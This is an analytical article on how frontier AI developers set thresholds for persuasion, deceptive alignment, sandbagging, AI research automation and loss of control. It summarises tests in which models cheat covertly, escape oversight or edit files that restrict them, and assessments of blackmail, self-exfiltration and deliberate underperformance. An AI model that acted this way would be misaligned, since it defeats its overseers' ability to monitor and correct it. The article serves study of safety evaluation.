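Anthropic had no threshold for persuasion either. In a footnote to its policy, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but believed the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

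Anthropic did test how Opus 4 responded to requests for propaganda. Influence operations were one of many topics in a large set of harmful requests, and the model responded harmlessly to more than 98% of the whole set. Like OpenAI's nuclear tests, this test measures a model's willingness to help. A model that refused every such request could still be extremely persuasive if someone got past its safeguards.

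### Deceptive alignment

*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. Google DeepMind calls the abilities such a model would need *instrumental reasoning* and has two CCLs for them. At Level 1, a model knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At Level 2, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

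Google DeepMind tested Deep Think with two sets of challenges, one for stealth and one for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model answers customer support requests, and its goal is to close as many as it can without breaking company rules. It can close more by cheating, but an overseer may catch it. The situational awareness tests often require the model to notice that it can give itself more freedom, for example by editing a file that limits what it can do.

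Deep Think solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google DeepMind left out a fifth stealth challenge because earlier models had solved it, and assumed that Deep Think could too. It concluded that the model had reached neither level, although outside testing was still under way.

In these challenges, the model is instructed to pursue a goal by stealth, so they measure whether it can deceive, not whether it would do so on its own initiative. A model that fails them is probably not skilled enough to be a serious threat, provided it was trying, but one that passes may still be harmless.

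Anthropic had no threshold for deception, but its system card for Claude Opus 4 was its first to include a long alignment assessment. The assessment covers hidden goals, blackmail, attempts by the model to copy itself out of the company's control, and deliberate underperformance on tests. Most of these concern the model's behaviour, but the assessment also covers the model's ability to carry out subtle sabotage. Without a threshold, none of the findings could trigger the ASL-3 Standard by itself.

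Anthropic's 2025 policy deals with misaligned goals through its thresholds for AI research. If a model reaches AI R&D-4, Anthropic must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing such goals and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

OpenAI studies two related abilities without setting thresholds for them. One is *sandbagging*, or doing worse on a test than in real use. If OpenAI finds it, the framework suggests better testing methods or a conservative estimate of what the model could have scored. The other is undermining safeguards, for instance by planting weaknesses in the code that implements them. If a model can do this and has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI's case for its safeguards has to account for this ability.

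Sandbagging also matters for every other verdict, because all three companies treat a low score in biology or hacking as a sign that the model lacks the ability. That inference fails if the model is holding back, so a company that does not look for sandbagging has less reason to trust its results in the domains it does assess.

Google DeepMind committed to less on its two misalignment levels than on its CCLs for weapons. In the September framework, it called its approach to misalignment "illustrative only" and set no rules for when the risk would be acceptable. xAI did set a numerical limit for loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its models must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That limit is easy to check, but MASK measures a model's honesty, not its ability to escape oversight.

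### AI research

A model that can do AI research might speed up the development of its successors so much that safety work could not keep up. All three companies had thresholds for this risk, but the thresholds measured different things.

| Threshold | What it requires | 2025 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | o3: below |
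| Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1, February | AI progress much faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x" | Deep Think: "Likely no" |
| Google DeepMind, Autonomy Level 1, February | Full automation of AI research at a competitive cost | Deep Think: not reached |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's job at Anthropic | Opus 4: below |

OpenAI's threshold is about how much a model helps researchers, Google DeepMind's uplift level is about the pace of progress, and Anthropic's threshold is about replacing a person. If researchers spend half their time writing code and a model makes that part four times as fast, they work 1.6 times as fast overall. That might be as useful as a good assistant, so the model could reach OpenAI's High threshold. The speedup would not double the pace of progress, and the model would not reach Anthropic's AI R&D-4 if a researcher still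 had to direct it.

Another model might do everything an entry-level researcher does and nothing harder. It would reach AI R&D-4, but it might speed up AI progress only slightly if that progress depended mainly on senior researchers' ideas or the supply of chips. If running the model cost more than a researcher's salary, it would also fail the cost condition in Google DeepMind's autonomy level.

The choice of baseline matters here, as it does in biology. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI compares its models with the researchers of 2024, and estimated that with a 2021 baseline the models would already have been very close to High in April 2025. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a 2021 baseline.

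Anthropic published the most detailed evidence. Its policy lets it rule out AI R&D-4 if a model cannot do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On these tasks, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems, short of the required half. But it succeeded in 33% of attempts at removing near-duplicate lines from a file, above the cut-off of 20%.

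Anthropic therefore also relied on harder tests. In one set, based on scaled-down versions of its own research projects, Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the 0.6 that would have prompted a closer look. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 scored lower partly because the prompts had been written for the older model, so 0.355 may understate what Opus 4 could do.

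Four members of Anthropic's technical staff also spent more than two hours each trying the model on their own work. None thought it could replace a junior researcher. Four answers are weak evidence of opinion across the company. Even if 30% of its researchers would have said yes, there was a 24% chance that none of these four would. But for AI R&D-4, such a survey has an advantage over any test of biological weapons, because the respondents do the job in question.

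Google DeepMind tested Deep Think on RE-Bench, a public set of seven research tasks that each take a person several hours, but left out two tasks that required internet access. Deep Think averaged 0.96 on a scale based on a carefully prepared human solution, but it did worse than human experts overall and did not reach the alert threshold. The company considers the tasks simpler than most real research because they require little background knowledge of a project.

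Google DeepMind had no separate test for acceleration. It reasoned that a model too weak to trigger the alert for automation was very unlikely to speed up much of the research process. This is plausible but not certain, since a model that can't finish a project alone can still save researchers a lot of time. The company's detailed finding was "Likely no", but its summary table lists the result as "CCL not reached", without qualification.

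In September, Google dropped the example of a doubling and now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It can also now judge this from information about its own progress, arguing that, unlike with weapons, no outsider is likely to put more effort into using its models for AI research than Google does. Internal records may well be better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or compare it with another company's.

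Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not trying to rule out the same capability, so this difficulty does not show that Opus 4.5 is ahead of their models in AI research.

### Why silence is not a finding of safety

A company may leave out a domain because it considers the danger small or because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, and acknowledges that its untracked research areas could still contribute to severe harm. Anthropic wrote that capabilities without a threshold "could pose serious risks" and that it had not yet worked out where the threshold should be.

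Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous in some domain, and a test would detect 80% of dangerous models with no false alarms. The chance falls to about 2% if the model passes the test, but stays at 10% if nobody runs it. A reader who treats an untested model as if it had passed underestimates its risk by a factor of more than four.

A policy can also lead a developer to treat an untracked risk as acceptable. Under its September framework, Google considers the severe risk from a model acceptable for development and release if its assessment shows that the model has reached no critical capability level (CCL). That is reasonable if the CCLs cover every serious danger, but before Google added one for manipulation, a model could have been extremely manipulative without reaching any CCL. Google says it keeps looking for more risk domains, and it may apply safeguards for reasons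 other than CCLs.

A company with a longer list of thresholds isn't necessarily more careful. Anthropic had a threshold for Opus 4's nuclear knowledge but none for its hacking ability, yet it published far more about the hacking. To find out what a company has ruled out, a reader needs both the list of thresholds and the tests behind each verdict.

### The domains in 2026

All three companies have changed their policies since these verdicts, and OpenAI now has two relevant documents.

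| Company | Domains | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research | Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer in the weapons thresholds |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement in one framework; CBRN, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control in the other | Manipulation back on the list, without risk levels |
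| Google DeepMind | CBRN and cyber attacks in the April 2026 version; also manipulation, AI research and misalignment in that of September 2025 | Extra, lower levels in some domains |

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and described its AI research threshold in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress, roughly the measure that Google had removed from its own threshold five months earlier. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July.

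OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU rules. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the figures in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still treats manipulation as an exploratory subject and prefers to monitor how people use its models rather than test the models for manipulation before release.

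The document also has three levels for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A model at the second level can reliably evade many kinds of test, and one at the third can act so stealthily that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. The third level closely resembles Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning Level 2.

OpenAI also tracks nuclear and radiological weapons again, but only in part. It lists CBRN as a single category with three levels. The second level uses the wording of the old High threshold and covers only known biological and chemical threats. The third repeats the Critical threshold, whose examples are all biological. A model whose only dangerous capability was helping a novice build a radiological device would still not clearly fit either level.
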